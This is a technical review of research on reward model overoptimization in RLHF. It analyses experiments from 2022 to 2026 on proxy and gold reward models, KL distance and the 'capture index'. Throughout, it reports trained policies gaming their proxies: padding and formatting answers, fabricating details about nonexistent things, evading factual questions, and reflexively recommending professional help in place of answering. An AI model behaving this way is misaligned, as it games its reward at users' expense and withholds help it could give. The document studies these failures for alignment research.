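The appendix gives standard errors (after the ± signs) but not sample sizes. If the pairs are independent, the errors imply that each reward model was tested on roughly 600 pairs in the first column, 1,800 in the second and 600 in the third. The 60.4% figure for two labelers would be based on only about 70 pairs.

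PPO trained the 6.7-billion-parameter policy against the reward model of the same size, moving the policy 14 nats from its starting point. Over that distance, the reward model's on-policy accuracy fell by 7.4 percentage points, about three times the standard error of the difference. The fall is therefore probably real, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the policy had found errors in the reward model.

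The other rows serve as a control because this policy wasn't optimized against the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model or ROUGE. Their accuracies still fell, by 10.1 and 7.0 points. Two labelers also agreed with each other less often, though that estimate is imprecise. If PPO had mainly exploited errors specific to the reward model it optimized, that model's accuracy should have fallen more than the others'. It fell about as much, which suggests that the pairs had become harder to rank. The 1.3-billion-parameter model is an imperfect control because both reward models were trained on the same labels and may share errors, but ROUGE doesn't use those labels.

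The random-noise baseline could also explain a drop of this size. Under this baseline, a proxy's accuracy falls from 69.7% to 62.3% if the typical spread of its scores on a post narrows to 57% of its initial value. The published tables don't include the spread, so this explanation is untested.

The test text was also familiar to the retrained reward models, because their training data included about 8,300 comparisons between two summaries by the same PPO policy, at 9.4 or 19.0 nats. A reward model trained only on pairs from before PPO might well have scored below 62.3%.

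Always picking the longer summary was almost as accurate after PPO as before. This rule ended up less than two points behind the smaller reward model, so the model added little on these pairs beyond a word count. People still much preferred this policy's summaries to those from its starting point. On-policy accuracy can evidently fall by seven points while quality improves a lot, so an onset defined by such a fall would come before any harm.

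### Calibration of a chat reward model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, tested whether a given gap between reward model scores for chat answers still predicts human preferences as it should, which neither curve in the summary experiment shows. Crowdworkers talked with language models of up to 52 billion parameters and chose between two responses at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful response. In others they tried to provoke bad behavior, known as red-teaming, and picked the more harmful response. The team trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on the main dataset of about 140,000 comparisons.

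To test calibration, they held out 35% of the comparisons and grouped these pairs by the difference between the two responses' scores. For each group, they plotted how often crowdworkers had chosen the higher-scoring response. The formula for paired comparisons predicts this share from the score gap, so a gap of 0.5, for example, should give 62%. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data matched the predicted shares very closely. Those trained on both kinds of data were slightly underconfident, as crowdworkers chose the higher-scoring response somewhat more often than predicted.

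Bai and colleagues concluded that if a policy reliably achieves a given reward, people should prefer its responses at a predictable rate, provided that the scores stay within the range of the calibration test. Because optimization tends to push scores out of that range, they also plotted accuracy for only the pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold. Accuracy fell as they raised the threshold.

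They gave three causes. Telling two sophisticated answers apart may take more ability than telling a good one from a bad one. Very good answers were also scarce in the training data, so the reward models had little chance to learn to tell them apart. And two answers that both score highly have similar scores, which would happen even if the scores were only random noise.

Bunching doesn't move the calibration curve, but a lack of ability or data could. A gap of 0.5 between two excellent answers might then mean a 55% chance that people prefer the higher-scored one, instead of 62%. Later in the paper, Bai and colleagues describe their reward models as less calibrated at high scores, but the two plots don't establish that. One shows calibration for all score levels together, and the other shows accuracy at high levels without separating the pairs by score gap. A calibration plot for high-scoring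 pairs alone would have shown whether the description is right.

The team did find some confident mistakes on answers unlike those in the training data. On a small test set they wrote by hand, their reward model scored the better answer higher 86% of the time, but it was very wrong on three pairs. Each of those pairs contained an admission of ignorance and a polished, detailed but misleading answer. In the worst case, which was a question about how US presidential elections work, the reward model scored an answer with the wrong number of electors much higher than one suggesting a web search. The training comparisons contain only answers from language models, which may explain why a person could write pairs that the reward model misjudged so badly. Good calibration on held-out pairs from the same source does not protect against such mistakes.

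### One reward model to train, another to check

Collecting human labels for every checkpoint is slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues used a cheaper check. They split their comparisons into two random halves and trained a reward model on each. They then trained the policy with reinforcement learning against one model, the proxy, and used the other only to score the policy's answers during training. If the policy exploited a quirk the proxy had learned from its half of the data, the second model should score those answers lower than the proxy did.

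The experiment had two versions, each with policies of seven sizes. Every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter proxy in one version and against a proxy of its own size in the other. Checking models of all seven sizes then scored each policy, giving 49 combinations per version. Only differences between scores have meaning, so before comparing models, the team subtracted from each model's scores its average on a common set of several thousand samples.

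The proxy's scores closely matched the checking model's at first. After about 150,000 training samples they began to diverge, with the proxy giving higher scores. Bai and colleagues saw this general pattern in every case and interpreted it as overoptimization of the proxy.

The split may have grown gradually, even though it looks sudden. Suppose the proxy and the checking model have only independent random errors, equal spreads and a correlation of 0.9. A policy that gains 1 point on the proxy will then gain 0.9 on the checking model, and a policy that gains 4 points will gain 3.6. The gap grows from 0.1, which would be hard to see on a plot, to 0.4, although the relation between the models hasn't changed. A change in that relation would show up as a fall in the ratio of the checking model's gain to the proxy's.

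The team concluded that larger reward models are more robust. Small policies trained against equally small proxies eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter checking model, while policies of the same size trained against the large proxy did better.

A second piece of evidence is weaker. At 200,000 training samples, larger checking models showed bigger differences between small and large policies, which the team interpreted as a better ability to tell good policies from bad. Subtracting an average gives two reward models the same zero point but not the same scale, so a model whose scores are more spread out will show bigger differences even if it is no better at telling policies apart. Small policies were also harder to train stably, and their answers were unusual for every reward model from the start because nearly all the training comparisons came from 52-billion-parameter models.

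The split controls for little besides the choice of training examples, so it can miss errors that both reward models share. Both halves come from the same crowdworkers talking to the same language models, and all the reward models went through the same kinds of pretraining. If both overrate a confident tone by 1 point, a policy that learns to sound confident gains that point from each, and the two curves stay together while its answers get no better. The election answer shows how such an error could arise, since neither half contains human-written traps of that kind.

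Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive for this reason. Close agreement between the two models up to 150,000 samples can't show that the proxy agreed with people up to that point, because an error that both models share may have begun to matter much earlier. A smaller bias runs in the other direction, because each model was trained on only half of the comparisons, and a proxy trained on all of them might have agreed with people for longer.

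The human labels in the summary experiment can reveal any error the labelers would notice, whatever its origin. The second reward model in the split-data test can score thousands of answers at every checkpoint, but it can't reveal an error it shares with the proxy. If the two models' scores diverge by more than random noise would explain, the proxy has a fault, but similar scores don't rule one out.

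### Reward and the square root of KL distance

The 150,000-sample figure counts training samples, so it can't be compared directly with the KL distances in the summary experiment. The KL penalty does little to help with the comparison. Bai and colleagues set its coefficient at 0.001 and noted that the KL distance was typically below 100 nats. At 100 nats, that penalty subtracts only 0.1 points of reward, while the summary policy's coefficient of 0.05 subtracted 0.95 points at 19 nats.

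For much of training, the proxy score rose almost linearly with the square root of KL distance, so moving from 4 to 16 nats would add about as much reward as moving from 16 to 36.

Their explanation starts from a very small change of size ε to the policy. KL distance is zero at the starting policy and can't be negative, so near the start it grows with the square of the change. The starting policy was not already optimized for the reward, so its average reward can rise in direct proportion to the change:

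KL ≈ a × ε² and reward gain ≈ b × ε, so reward gain ≈ (b/√a) × √KL

where a and b are constants that depend on the direction of the change. Bai and colleagues took the straight line as a sign that most of training stays in the region where this approximation holds. They speculated that such training mostly concentrates the policy on behavior it already had and teaches it few new skills.

The inference is uncertain. If scores are normally distributed, the ideal policy follows the same square-root law at any KL distance, so a straight line is compatible with a large change in the policy. The team also guessed that the line might be an upper bound on reward, and others later proved square-root limits of this kind. The line relates KL distance only to the proxy score, so it doesn't show whether people agreed with the proxy.

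### Crowdworkers' ratings of checkpoints

To test the proxy score against human preferences, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare checkpoints from a later training run. Each crowdworker chatted with two checkpoints at once and chose between their responses at every turn. The team converted the choices into Elo scores, in which a rating difference corresponds to an expected win rate. A one-point difference in proxy score equals about 174 Elo points, or a 73% win rate.

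Crowdworkers rated the policy much higher after training than before, but the improvement was smaller than the proxy had predicted. This gap does not directly measure the proxy's error, for reasons given in the team's appendix.

The proxy's prediction was based on single responses added to the ends of existing conversations, which other models had helped write. In the crowdworkers' conversations, the two checkpoints had written all the earlier responses. When the team applied the proxy to those conversations, it predicted a much smaller improvement. A substantial part of the proxy's apparent failure therefore came from comparing two different sets of conversations.

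Adding up score gaps can also exaggerate a prediction. If checkpoint C scores 2 points higher than B, and B scores 2 points higher than A, then C is predicted to beat A by 4 points, which means winning 98% of comparisons. But human preferences need not fit on a single scale, so the true gap between C and A may be smaller than 4 points even if the 88% win rate predicted for each 2-point gap is correct.

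The team also counted which response the proxy ranked higher in each crowdworker comparison and computed Elo scores from those rankings. The result was much the same as when they averaged the proxy's scores. The proxy still overestimated the improvement on the same conversations that the crowdworkers had judged, which is better evidence of a real fault in the proxy than the original gap. However, using rankings can also inflate the Elo score. If people have a 70% chance of preferring one checkpoint's answer in every comparison, a perfectly calibrated proxy would rank that answer first every time, and the Elo score computed from its rankings would be too high.

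Bai and colleagues attributed the remaining fault to a lack of comparisons between high-scoring answers. The same lack had affected an earlier policy, which recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Its average score on red-teaming prompts lay in the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, while its average on helpfulness prompts lay well within the usual range. The team judged the policy overoptimized for harmlessness and underoptimized for helpfulness. Crowdworkers had always picked the more harmful response when red-teaming, so the data contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request, and a plain refusal was enough for a very high score.

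Checking where the policy's scores fall in the training distribution requires no new labels. The check can show that few human choices support the proxy's score for an answer, but not that the score is wrong.

### New comparisons from trained policies

To address this, the team collected comparisons from the trained policies. About once a week for five weeks, they had crowdworkers compare answers from their latest policies, added the new choices to the old data, and trained new reward models and policies from scratch. This added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons. Since reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, they deployed several checkpoints at once to keep the data diverse.

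The final reward model, trained on all the data, had different accuracies on held-out comparisons from three sources:

| Source of the compared answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Models before reinforcement learning | 74% |
| Best-of-n sampling, usually with n = 16 | 70% |
| Policies trained by reinforcement learning | 67% |

The fall of seven points is about the same as in the summary experiment, and the reward model had again trained on answers of each kind. If the same reward model had selected both answers, random noise alone would be expected to cause a larger fall for best-of-16, to about 65%. That estimate doesn't apply exactly, because an earlier reward model selected the answers and some pairs came from two different models, but a fall to 70% is still no evidence of a fault. In a separate best-of-n test with n = 1, 4, 16 and 64, crowdworkers preferred the results at each increase in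 n, so human preference had not started to decline at n = 64, or 3.2 nats.

To test whether the new comparisons helped, the team trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with the same settings, changing only the data used to train their reward models. One reward model was trained on about 44,000 comparisons of answers from before reinforcement learning, and the other on the same number of comparisons, divided equally among the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model had trained on the mixture. Because the two datasets were the same size, the improvement must have come from which answers people had compared. The team didn't measure how much each new reward model improved on pairs of answers from the current policy, which would have shown directly whether retraining restored agreement.

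## Gold reward models: the 2022 curves and a 2026 test

Human labels cost too much to test dozens of reward models at many KL distances. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI replaced the labelers with a large reward model. It chooses the better answer in each training comparison, and smaller proxy reward models are trained on those choices. After a policy is optimized against a proxy, both the proxy and the large model score the policy's answers, with the large model's score serving as the gold score.

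The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on following instructions. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The main policy, a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the answer with the higher gold score was always labeled as the preferred one. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the team kept 10,000 for testing.

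Such labels don't show how close each pair was, so a proxy trained on them is miscalibrated. After the experiments, the team rescaled each proxy's scores to fit the gold model's probabilities. They also set the starting policy's average score to 0 and the variance of the gold scores to 1.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which describes the same design, explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy to imitate the fact that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. But Gao and colleagues warn that reward models correlate substantially with one another, so a proxy may agree with a gold model for longer than it would with people.

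One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a proxy with 12 million parameters ranked 10 answers, the top one was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top answer of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The top answer of 30,000 described a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Scores on a single prompt are this erratic, and only averages over many prompts give smooth curves. The gold model also makes mistakes that a person would not.

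### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold score against d, the square root of the KL distance, and fitted one formula to each method:

best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

The coefficients a and b take different values in the two formulas. A larger a makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger b makes it turn down sooner. The team found both formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (5.9 nats), then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000 (10 nats). The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right near the start of training, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

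The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so

peak at d = a/(2b), with a gold score of a²/(4b)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so

peak at d = exp(a/b − 1), with a gold score of b × exp(a/b − 1)

The paper shows its coefficients as points on plots and does not print their values, so this example uses invented ones:

| | Best-of-n (a = 1, b = 0.25) | Reinforcement learning (a = 1, b = 0.4) |
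|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| KL distance at the peak, in nats | 4.0 | 20 |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.00 | 1.79 |
| Gold score later on | 0.66 at 10 nats | 0.79 at 100 nats |
| KL distance where the gain is gone, in nats | 16 | 148 |

The reinforcement learning peak depends exponentially on the ratio of a to b, so a small error in the fitted coefficients can cause a large error in the predicted onset. In this example, cutting b by a quarter moves the best-of-n peak from 4 to 7 nats, but the reinforcement learning peak from 20 to 106 nats.

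The curve is also flat near its peak. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gain at twice the peak's KL distance is only 8% below the maximum. With noisy scores, a run would have to continue well past its peak before it was clear that the gold score was falling.

If the proxy's errors were only normally distributed noise, b would be close to zero for best-of-n. The winner's average proxy score would stay between 1.29 and 1.34 times d for every n from 4 to 10,000, and the gold score would be a fixed fraction of it, so both would rise almost linearly with d. A clearly positive b therefore means that the proxy's errors are not just normally distributed noise.

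Gao and colleagues explain the two coefficients by two kinds of Goodhart effect. The proxy score rose roughly linearly with d, and they suggest that the difference between its slope and a measures ordinary noise. They attribute b mostly to extremal Goodhart, where the policy's answers fall outside the range the proxy was trained on. For instance, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

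This division is only an interpretation. The proxy curves were not quite straight, and the team found no formula that fit them well. Heavy-tailed errors can also bend the gold curve downward even if the kind of answer doesn't change.

### What moves the peak

**Proxy size.** In the best-of-n experiments, both a and b changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its parameter count. In reinforcement learning, the same value of a fitted every size, while b fell as proxies grew. A smaller b makes the gold reward peak later and higher, so a policy can be optimized further against a larger proxy before its gold reward starts to fall.

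**Amount of data.** More comparisons also gave higher gold scores and a smaller gap between proxy and gold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which has a loss of 0.693. Repeating the data didn't help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655. But the coefficients did not follow a clean trend as the data grew, so the paper has no formula for how many comparisons a given KL distance requires.

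In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters against a gold model with 70 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192, a KL divergence of 8 nats. Each proxy's highest gold gain grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation between datasets, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Growth in line with log M fit nearly as well, at 99.0%, but with noise-free labels the square root fit the two larger proxies better by a statistically significant margin.

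Growth this slow is discouraging. The quantity √(log M) rises by only 40% while M grows 500-fold. Aouad and colleagues also proved a limit for a simplified model with independent, normally distributed gold scores:

gold gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(KL, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores and p is the share of all possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Past a KL distance of about log(pM), further optimization can't raise the limit, because the comparisons hold no more information about which answers are best. A developer with ten times the data should therefore allow only about 2.3 more nats of KL distance.

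The limit caps the gold score but doesn't imply that the score will fall. In the construction that comes close to the limit, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold score given the comparisons, and optimizing it harder never lowers the expected gold score. The expected score can fall only if the proxy makes worse use of its data.

The team enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The gains may therefore have come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons.

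**Policy size.** Gao and colleagues also tried a 6-billion-parameter policy. It started from a higher gold score than the smaller policy and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. They tested only these two sizes.

**Optimization method.** Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Without a penalty, its KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The two methods looked more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score, as in the earlier comparison with human labels. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy score to match best-of-n, but later reached a higher peak gold score.

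**KL penalty.** None of these reinforcement learning runs used a KL penalty. In a separate test with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength and found that the gold score depended only on the KL distance the policy had reached. A stronger penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, much as ending the run early would. At a given KL distance, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so the gap between them widened. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

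**Retraining the proxy.** The formula also gives a prediction for developers who retrain the proxy as the policy improves. Suppose they cover a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each round. If a and b stay the same, and distances measured by d add up, each round gains (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and the total is

gold score = d(a − b log d + b log k)

Retraining thus adds b × d × log k. In the invented example, a policy at 100 nats would have a gold score of 0.79 with one proxy and 6.3 with four in succession. The second score is far too optimistic, because a stays the same in every round, as if the policy had as much room to improve in the last round as in the first. The team presented the formula as a simplified analysis and did not test it.

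### The same averages with different accuracy

None of these curves shows how often the proxy and the gold model rank two answers the same way. Gao and colleagues published average scores and each proxy's loss on held-out pairs, but the same averages could come from very different pairwise accuracies.

In a hypothetical example, a policy is just past its gold peak. Between two checkpoints, its average proxy score rises by 1 and its average gold score falls by 0.5. At the earlier checkpoint, proxy and gold scores are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.7, so on-policy accuracy is 75%.

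In one scenario, the policy adds the same padding to every answer, which raises each answer's proxy score by 1 point and lowers its gold score by 0.5. The order of the answers doesn't change on either scale, so accuracy is still 75%, even though the proxy wrongly rewards padding.

In another version, the policy pads only half of its answers, but twice as heavily. Those answers gain 2 points on the proxy and lose 1 on the gold score, and the rest don't change, so the averages are the same as before. Half of all pairs now match a padded answer with an unpadded one, and the proxy ranks only 32% of these correctly. Its accuracy across all pairs is 53%.

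Both versions would produce the same plot of average scores, but only the uneven padding affects the next training update. In that update, the proxy's mistake pushes the policy toward padding every answer.

### Preference training without a reward model

The reinforcement learning curve also appears with DPO and related methods, which have no separate proxy reward model. These methods raise the probability of the preferred answer in each training pair relative to the rejected one. This gives the policy an implicit reward for each answer, proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability at the start of training.

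Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three direct alignment algorithms (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 supplied the gold label by choosing between the policy's summary and one from the dataset. The policy's win rate rose and then fell as KL distance grew, except that the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. With a loose constraint, most runs did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data.

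The formula d(a − b log d) fitted these win rates with half the error of a parabola in KL distance. A parabola in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the first formula. The win rates are too noisy to show which of these two is right, since each comes from 256 prompts and so has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. As in 2022, the win rates rose and then fell as KL distance grew. The choice of formula matters mainly for extrapolating to larger KL distances, where the two diverge.

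Rafailov and colleagues also checked how often the implicit reward ranked preference pairs correctly. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no relation to the policy's win rate. For IPO the relation was weak, and it disappeared when models of the same size were compared, because it came entirely from larger models doing better on both measures. Accuracy on the preference data may therefore not show that a policy has passed its peak.

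### A test with two gold models

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, October 2026) reports a similar experiment with recent open models. The policies and proxies had 1 to 2 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. All the proxies learned from the same pool of about 111,500 pairs, which contained equal numbers of answers from each family's starting policy.

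The Qwen proxy learned faster than the others. After training on 20,000 pairs, it reached a held-out accuracy of 86.6%, against 79.7% for Llama and 78.6% for OLMo. For reinforcement learning, the team therefore used a Qwen proxy trained on 3,000 pairs and a Llama proxy with the same accuracy, 79.8%, so that any difference between the two in later training couldn't come from a difference in starting accuracy.

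The gold score was the average from two 8-billion-parameter reward models, one built from Qwen and one from Llama. To check it, the team asked language models from other families to act as judges, choosing between two answers in both orders. On 444 test pairs, the rates of agreement were:

| Scorers | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The two gold models | 91.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B and the gold score | 85.4% |
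| Gemma 4 31B and the gold score | 86.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 and the gold score, where Haiku made a choice | 87.0% |

Haiku often picked the same position after the two answers were swapped, which counts as no choice. Treating those cases as half right lowers its agreement to about 79%. The Qwen-based gold model favored Qwen answers by about 0.05 standard deviations relative to the Llama-based one, which is too small to matter here.

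These checks make it unlikely that the results reflect the quirks of a single gold model. The proxies agreed with the gold score 80% of the time, almost as often as the judges did, although on different pairs. Small differences between proxy and gold may therefore be within the gold score's own error.

Each reinforcement learning run lasted 600 steps, with eight answers to each of 64 prompts per step and a KL penalty coefficient of 0.005. The team ran each pairing of a Qwen or Llama policy with a Qwen or Llama proxy three times. Every 10 steps, the policy answered the same 500 test prompts. For best-of-n, the team drew 256 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which reaches a KL divergence of about 4.5 nats.

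### The capture index

Wang and colleagues borrow their terms from the economics of regulation. Proxy reward that the gold score doesn't support is "rent", and the share of the proxy gain that consists of rent is the *capture index*:

capture index = 1 − (gain in gold score)/(gain in proxy score)

They measure both gains in standard deviations of the scores that the three families' starting policies received. If the proxy score rises by 2.0 and the gold score by 1.2, the index is 0.4. An index of 0 means the gold score has risen as much as the proxy score, 1 means the gold score is back where it started, and anything above 1 means it is lower than at the start. The ratio is unstable when the proxy score has barely moved, so they computed it only for proxy gains of at least 0.25.

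In one run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, the index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. The gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed level while the proxy score continued to climb, so nearly all of the later proxy gain was rent. The averages for each combination were:

| Policy and proxy | Best-of-n at 4 nats | Reinforcement learning at 4 nats | Reinforcement learning at step 600 |
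|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy, Qwen proxy | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Qwen policy, Llama proxy | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| Llama policy, Qwen proxy | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Llama policy, Llama proxy | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

Under the normal-noise baseline, the gold gain in standardized units is r times the proxy gain, where r is the correlation between the two scores. This index should therefore equal 1 − r however far the optimization goes. The Qwen and Llama proxies had correlations of 0.713 and 0.708 with the gold score, so the predicted index is about 0.29 for both.

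Best-of-n came close to the baseline's prediction. Its four index values average 0.31, and the gold score had not turned down by n = 256. Better proxies also had lower indices, as the baseline predicts. At n = 64, the average index across the nine combinations of policy and proxy family was 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs, 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000. Random noise is enough to explain most of the best-of-n results at these distances.

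The choice of units can't explain why the index rises during the reinforcement learning runs. In the Qwen run, the gold gain per unit of proxy gain fell from 0.93 to 0.61, a drop of about a third whatever the units. Units do affect the level of the index, so the comparison with 0.29 is rough, because the standard deviations mix differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt.

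The low value at step 50 also departs from the baseline, in the policy's favor. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning averages over many answers. Best-of-n can select an answer that the proxy overrates by chance, but a policy has to learn habits that raise the proxy score across thousands of prompts, where purely random errors cancel out. Habits that the proxy and the gold score both reward give an index near zero. Once the policy has learned those, most of the habits left to learn are ones that only the proxy rewards.

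Wang and colleagues found several such habits. With the Qwen policy and Qwen proxy, stripping the formatting from answers at step 600 eliminated 35% of the rent. At step 100 the same test gave −20%, meaning that formatting then added more to the gold score than to the proxy score. Best-of-n, which can only choose among the starting policy's answers, showed no rent from formatting.

Although the two proxies were equally accurate, they also led to different kinds of bad answers. Of 300 neutral factual questions, the Qwen policy trained against the Llama proxy left 67% unanswered, up from 10% before training, and the Llama policy left 98% unanswered, up from 21%. They typically explained how to look the answer up instead. When asked about studies, laws and towns that don't exist, policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details 97% to 100% of the time, up from 83% and 95%. Fabrication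 rose much less than evasion because the starting policies already fabricated details so often.

Training did not amplify every fault in the proxies. Both proxies scored answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion about the same as answers that didn't, with differences between −0.21 and +0.18 standard deviations, while the gold score of the agreeing answers was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. After training, the policies were about as likely to agree with wrong suggestions as before. Training against a proxy that scores answers with and without a flaw almost equally does little to encourage the flaw, though an accuracy test would still count the proxy's wrong rankings as errors.

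At 4 nats, reinforcement learning had a lower index than best-of-n in three of the four combinations. This is weak evidence about which method is safer, because a policy trained with reinforcement learning passes 4 nats in the first few steps. By step 600, the Qwen policies were at 112 and 119 nats and the Llama policies at 179 and 261, far beyond what best-of-n could reach. The estimates at 4 nats are also imprecise, with a margin of about ±0.1.

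### Plateau or slow decline

In the 2026 test, the gold score rose and then leveled off, rather than falling after its rise as it did in the 2022 experiments. Across the four combinations, the final gold score was between 0.00 and 0.10 standard deviations below its smoothed peak. The same calculation gave an average loss of 0.02 standard deviations in simulations with no true loss, so some of these losses may be noise.

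The two results conflict less than they seem to. If the proxy score rises in proportion to d with slope c, the formula from Gao and colleagues implies that

capture index = 1 − a/c + (b/c) log d

The index then rises steadily with log d. At the gold peak it equals 1 − b/c, which is less than 1, so an index of 0.41 or 0.66 doesn't show that the gold score is still rising toward its peak.

The 2022 curve is also nearly flat around its peak, so a policy can go somewhat past the peak and lose little gold score. The Qwen run's gold score peaked at step 370 of 600. If KL distance then grew in proportion to the number of steps, the policy finished at 1.6 times the distance at which the score peaked, where the formula predicts a loss of 3% of the total gain. The gold score had risen by about 1.2 standard deviations in these runs, so the predicted loss is about 0.04 standard deviations. The measured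 loss, averaged over three runs, was 0.03. If KL had grown with the square of the number of steps, as it did in 2022 without a penalty, the predicted loss would be about 0.2, which the team would have noticed. A slow decline like the one in 2022 therefore remains possible.

Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy can drift. They tested other penalty strengths, mostly with a single run each. A coefficient of 0.001 gave a loss of 0.067 standard deviations, while coefficients of 0.01 and 0.05 gave losses of at most 0.007. A larger loss under a weaker penalty fits their explanation. But the 0.067 loss is within the range of 0.00 to 0.10 they found at the standard setting, and they describe that run as exploratory.

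The explanation is harder to accept as it stands because the policies moved 112 to 261 nats from their starting point, so the penalty did not keep them close to it. In the normal model, an ideal policy could reach the Qwen policy's proxy gain, about 2 standard deviations, within a few nats. Most of the KL in these runs must therefore have come from changes that barely affect the proxy score. The proxy score also kept rising after the gold score had leveled off, despite the penalty. If the penalty had only stopped the policy early on a fixed curve, as in 2022, both scores should have flattened together.

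Other work gives mixed support to the idea that a penalty protects the gold score. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the penalty limits the damage a bad proxy can do but doesn't improve the proxy, which is consistent with an index that kept rising. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty may not limit the damage if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. How developers apply the penalty also seems to matter. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (2026), weakening the penalty during training gave better gold scores than keeping it fixed. Periodically resetting the reference policy, from which the penalty measures distance, worked better still. Those results are hard to reconcile with the 2022 finding that the gold score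 depends only on KL distance.

The policies may also have run out of real improvements to make. Wang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the higher indices of the Llama policies, which started out weaker and, in their view, had less real quality to gain. The same limit could flatten the gold curve for any small policy, with or without a penalty. Rerunning the four combinations without a penalty, each to several times the KL distance of its gold peak, would help separate these explanations.

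## Accuracy on the current policy's own answers, with frozen and retrained reward models

Each policy update depends on how the proxy ranks the current policy's own answers, which a curve of average gold scores doesn't show. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) measured the accuracy of these rankings, called on-policy accuracy, in one small experiment. They also gave a reason to expect this accuracy to fall even if the reward model had learned from unlimited labels.

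### Why the best fit changes

Suppose the gold score is −(x − 2)², where x is the length of an answer in hundreds of words, so quality peaks at 200 words. The reward model can learn only a linear function of length. The starting policy nearly always writes fewer than 100 words, and in any pair of such answers the longer one is better, so the best line slopes upward and ranks almost every pair correctly. If training moves the policy to lengths spread evenly between 150 and 250 words, the same line ranks half the pairs correctly. If the lengths move to between 300 and 400 words, it ranks every pair incorrectly.

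More labels on the starting policy's answers would only estimate the upward slope more precisely. The best line for the long answers slopes downward, and no single line fits both groups. A reward model that could represent the whole curve could fit both. Since a language model gives every possible answer some probability, unlimited samples from the starting policy would include enough long answers for such a reward model to learn the whole curve.

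Ackermann and colleagues make the same argument for reward models in general. They assume that no setting of the network's weights reproduces human preferences exactly, so the weights that best fit one policy's answers are usually not the best fit for another's. Statisticians call this covariate shift under model misspecification. A simpler problem is that real reward models are trained on few labels for the kinds of answers a trained policy gives.

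The team's remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old labels, multiplying the loss on each pair by the pair's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. If both answers have become three times as likely, the pair counts nine times as much. This gives more weight to the answers the policy gives now.

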